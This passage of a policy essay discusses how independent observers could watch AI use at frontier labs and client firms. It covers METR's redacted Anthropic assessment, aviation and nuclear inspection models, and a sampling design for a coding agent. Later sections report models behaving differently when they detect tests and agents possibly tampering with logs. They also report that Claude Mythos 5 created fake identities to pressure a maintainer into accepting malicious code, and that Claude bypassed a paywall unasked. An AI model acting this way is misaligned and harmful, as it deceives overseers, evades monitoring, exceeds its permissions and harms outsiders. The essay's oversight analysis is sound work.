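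Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR relied on records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Nobody seems to have watched the researchers work, so the study was closer to an audit than to in-situ observation. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An observer could have helped to explain the gap between that figure and the twofold speedup in the title by recording what researchers did with the time they saved. They may have spent some of it waiting for a training run, or checking experiments they would not previously have attempted.

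Access to private records was still very useful. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

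A reader can also catch smaller faults from documents alone, without an observer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers cannot check much of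 its reasoning.

METR disclosed two other details that bear on its independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

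Disclosure terms vary between studies. For the Frontier Risk Report, companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. For an October review of Anthropic's work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), METR saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions. Most of the key evidence was redacted from the study with much deeper access, probably because that study contained far more information that a competitor would want. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness.

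### Field testing and frontier audits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tried a different approach in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which began in 2024. ARIA combines ordinary model testing, red-teaming (people try to make a system fail) and field testing (people use an application as a normal user might). Its pilot covered chat applications for planning meals, recommending travel and discussing television series without giving away the plot. Participants talked with the applications and answered questions about them, and assessors labelled the conversations.

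ARIA's field tests can reveal things that a benchmark misses, such as whether people notice a wrong answer. But the participants were doing assigned tasks with little at stake, much like the actors who tested Google's medical chatbot before real patients used it. The tests are a good middle step before a live trial, though they can't show how a tired employee uses the same application at work.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose auditing whole companies, including the models that staff use internally and the way managers make safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance and consider the lowest to be the best current practice. They recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It would give auditors more private information, so they would rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule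 out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

The auditors Brundage and colleagues propose would get access to model internals, records of computing use and interviews with staff, among other things. They would also choose their own measures and could change the scope when something unexpected came up. An auditor could then ask to sit in on a release decision or a shift spent monitoring agents. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. This would be especially useful for observers, since a company can change the model long before they finish writing their report.

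Staff at organisations that carry out outside evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research, helped write the proposal, and they have an interest in more of this work. Cotra, who also works at METR, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field is ready to verify very much. She argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to check and that investigators should first produce and publish better evidence. Her argument strongly supports observation, because an observer can describe what staff do before anyone has agreed on a standard for it.

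### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines have a well-developed way of observing crews at work without punishing them. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer rides in the cockpit on a scheduled flight and records how the crew handles problems. Although it is called an audit, it is observation of live work. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with US airlines in the 1990s, and the UN's aviation agency published a manual for it in 2002.

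Pilots already flew with examiners, but examiners can fail them, so pilots have good reason to follow the rules closely on those flights. Before cockpit observations begin, managers and pilots' representatives agree that nobody will be disciplined as a result. Crews can refuse an observer, and the observation forms don't include names. Many observers are pilots from the same airline, so they aren't independent in the sense used here. Airlines protect crews partly by having an outside body hold the data.

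The observer records "threats", such as bad weather or a late change of runway, along with the crew's errors and how the crew handled both. The observer also records errors that someone catches, which nobody would normally investigate. Afterwards, representatives of the managers and pilots check the entries and remove any supposed error that the airline's procedures allowed. The airline then chooses a few problems to work on and repeats the exercise some years later. Continental Airlines reported that approaches to landing that broke its stability rules fell by 70% between its audits in 1996 and 2000. The airline also trained its crews in managing errors during those years, so the drop can't be attributed to the observations alone.

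Much of this would work in an office. Programmers are more likely to let an observer see them approve a command without reading it if they know their manager won't find out. Recording how programmers recover from an agent's mistakes would also show which habits help them catch those mistakes, and a meeting with staff would help separate sensible workarounds from carelessness.

An observer in a cockpit can see both pilots, and most of what they do, for the whole flight. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps while its user is in a meeting, so its observer needs the logs from the start to fill in what happened between the user's decisions. Airlines can also compare observations made years apart on similar aircraft, whereas a firm may change its agents several times in a year.

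### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. They walk through the plant, watch operators and maintenance crews, attend meetings and read records of faults. They report to the Commission, which publishes inspection reports and can take action against the plant's owner.

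Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation precautions. Staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The regulator limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, normally to seven years, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The regulator recovers most of its budget through industry fees, but a plant can't choose its inspector or withhold payment after a bad report.

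Inspectors who are always on site can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were based at the site. They couldn't normally see that part of the reactor while it was running, and neither they nor the plant's managers had recognised how important the warning signs elsewhere were.

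A permanent team makes more sense at an AI developer than at each of its customers, because there are only a few leading developers and each has a great deal to inspect. METR's position at Anthropic has begun to look a little like this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. But METR is there by invitation, so Anthropic could turn down its individual requests, whereas the law backs a nuclear inspector's requests for access.

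Nuclear inspectors also have detailed technical requirements to check a plant against. There are no settled methods for judging whether people could lose control of an advanced AI system, as Cotra points out, so a resident AI inspector would have to do more research and less checking. A team in San Francisco would also learn little about what customers do with the model elsewhere.

### A design for a coding agent

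In a hypothetical deployment, a software firm with 300 programmers buys a coding agent from a frontier developer. The agent writes code, tests it and submits it for review, and staff give it 20,000 tasks in three months. The firm invites two outside observers to find out whether its staff supervise the agent properly. It can do this without putting the developer in charge of the study, which makes the observers more independent of the company with the most to lose from bad results.

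The observers choose three teams within the firm: one that builds new features, one that maintains an old payments system and one that responds to outages. They follow eight people in each team. A session covers one task, from when someone assigns it until someone accepts the work or gives up on it. The observers attend the parts that involve a person and use the log for the rest. They cover five sessions with each of the 24 people, or 120 in all.

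The observers pick the sessions at random from the firm's list of tasks. If programmers chose them, they might hold some tasks back, as participants in METR's second experiment did, or offer only tidy ones that they expected to go well.

| Moment | What the observer records | What the log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a task | Whether the person sets limits, and whether they discuss the risks with anyone | The exact instructions and permissions |
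| Approving a step | What the person reads first, and what else they are doing | The time taken and the decision |
| Reviewing the work | Whether they run the code, ask a colleague or just skim it | The files opened and the changes made |
| Taking over from the agent | How they work out what it has done | The agent's earlier steps |
| Dealing with a problem | Who notices it, and what they try before stopping the agent | Warnings and the time of each command |

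Both observers attend 30 of the sessions and fill in the form separately to check how well they agree. If each can cover three sessions a day, the fieldwork takes 25 working days. The form should have room for notes on anything it doesn't cover. Observers should speak up if they see someone about to cause serious damage, such as deleting customers' records, and mark that session as one they influenced.

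Suppose reviewers accept the agent's work without opening the changed files in 36 of the 120 sessions, or 30%. If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 23% to 39%. But each person's habits carry over between sessions. With *m* sessions per person and a correlation *r* between them, *n* sessions are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.2, the 120 sessions are equivalent to about 67, and the interval widens to between 20% and 42%. Watching more people would therefore narrow the interval more than watching the same people for longer. Even the wider interval is narrow enough for a manager deciding whether hasty reviews are a problem.

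Rare events need a different method, because observers would have to watch 598 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 200 sessions. This figure comes from the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule.

| How often the event happens | Chance of seeing it in 120 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5 sessions | Almost certain | 14 |
| Once in 20 | 99.8% | 59 |
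| Once in 200 | 45% | 598 |
| Once in 2,000 | 6% | 5,990 |

Two observers working separately would need 100 working days to watch 600 sessions, and might see the event only once. The log of 20,000 tasks would contain about 100 examples. Observers should therefore spend their time on common behaviour and leave rare events to a search of the logs.

An automated search of session logs also makes errors. Suppose an agent uses a password without permission in 100 of 20,000 sessions, and the search catches 90% of these sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Staff would have to read about 290 flagged sessions to find 90 real cases. To look for missed cases, they might read 600 randomly chosen unflagged sessions. Even if they found none, by the 3/*n* rule there could still be nearly 100 missed cases in the rest. A better check is to plant known examples in a copy of the log and count how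 many the search finds.

The agent must not be able to change the log of its actions. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and argued for treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security. The firm should send a copy of each entry straight to a store that the agent can't reach, and note which version of the model produced it. If the developer updates the model during the trial, the observers should report the periods before and after the update separately.

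Before the first visit, the firm and the observers should sign terms for publication. The firm gets 30 days to correct facts and can ask the observers to remove source code, customers' data and details of security holes it hasn't yet fixed. An outside arbitrator settles disagreements. The firm can't cancel the report, which must state how many passages the observers removed and why. The observers publish the coded form for every session without names, so readers can check the counts themselves, as they can with the London alerts. Managers never see an individual's forms, and the firm can discipline staff for what the observers record only if those staff caused harm on purpose.

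The firm should pay the whole fee into an account held by a third party, such as a university, before the work begins. The firm then can't withhold payment if it dislikes the findings, although observers who hope for another contract may still soften them.

### Secrecy, privacy, cost and capture

AI companies have a real reason to keep some information private. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to make faster progress. If faster progress is itself dangerous, publishing those details could do harm. But Cotra argues that companies learn safety methods mainly from one another's public documents, and that outside scientists can't judge the evaluators without seeing the evidence.

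A compromise is to publish a redacted version and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to see METR's unredacted findings and backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. The conflict should be much milder at a customer's firm, because a competitor could do little with the fact that 30% of reviewers don't open the files but might gain a lot from details of how a model learned.

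Users' privacy is harder to protect at home than at work. Programmers can consent to an observer, but their logs also contain messages from colleagues and customers who haven't agreed to anything. The observers can read the logs on the firm's own computers and take away only the completed forms. This wouldn't work for someone asking a chatbot about an illness at home. Researchers would need volunteers, and people with the most private questions would be the least likely to volunteer.

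The fieldwork would take ten person-weeks, split between two people, and training and analysis might double that. METR's study of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. Neither is expensive by the standards of a large AI company, but a small firm might struggle to justify the expense. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so money alone is not the obstacle for at least one evaluator. Skilled people may be scarcer than money, and they are the people AI companies most want to hire.

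Capture is a particular danger here. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company can be too kind to it without hiding anything. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and industry. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Rotating evaluators, as at nuclear plants, would also help, but those who move on take with them much of what they have learned about a complicated company. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

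### Models that recognise a test

Models can also change their behaviour when they detect that they are being tested. In 2025, researchers found that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones, and some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed one model's internal signs of recognising tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often. PulseAugur's 2026 summary of METR's review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists models' awareness of evaluation among the reasons that tests of their alignment might be weaker than they looked.

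Live work contains fewer of the signs by which a model could recognise a test, and observers have to avoid adding new ones. A coding agent may be able to read the firm's messages and calendars, so it could see a note such as "observers here to check the agent on Tuesday" before they arrive. Observers should keep their plans on separate computers and leave the agent's instructions unchanged. Comparing logs from observed and unobserved weeks would then help to detect changes in both the agent and the staff. Finding no difference would be only modest evidence that the agent isn't behaving as it would in a test, because a model that always suspects a test would behave the same way in both.

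Tests can also reach real people and systems. Bot Mutiny reports that during a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny also reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall unasked to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. Both tests and internal projects can affect outsiders, so a test plan should give them someone to contact.

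### Who has a right to watch

No US or EU law seems to give independent observers a general right to watch people use a frontier model. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to help. The accompanying Code of Practice asks signatories to use outside evaluators for models posing the most serious risks, with some exceptions. Both concern access to the model, so an evaluator could test it thoroughly without meeting anyone who uses it at work.

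The AI Act also lets public authorities make unannounced inspections of certain real-world trials of high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. This power covers trials held before a product goes on the market. An academic or a campaign group could not use it to enter a workplace.

METR's January 2026 guide for staff at AI companies also covers state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws rely mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. California also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and protects some employees who report dangers. Those employees may be the best-placed witnesses, but they aren't independent and may notice only what seems unusual to an insider.

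Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, a signatory. Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Under such a pledge, companies can choose their partners and negotiate terms, and a company could meet it with an evaluator who only reads documents.

Customers of AI companies, such as hospitals and software firms, can invite observers now if their staff agree and their contracts and privacy law allow it. They control their own offices and usually have logs of what their staff ask an agent to do.
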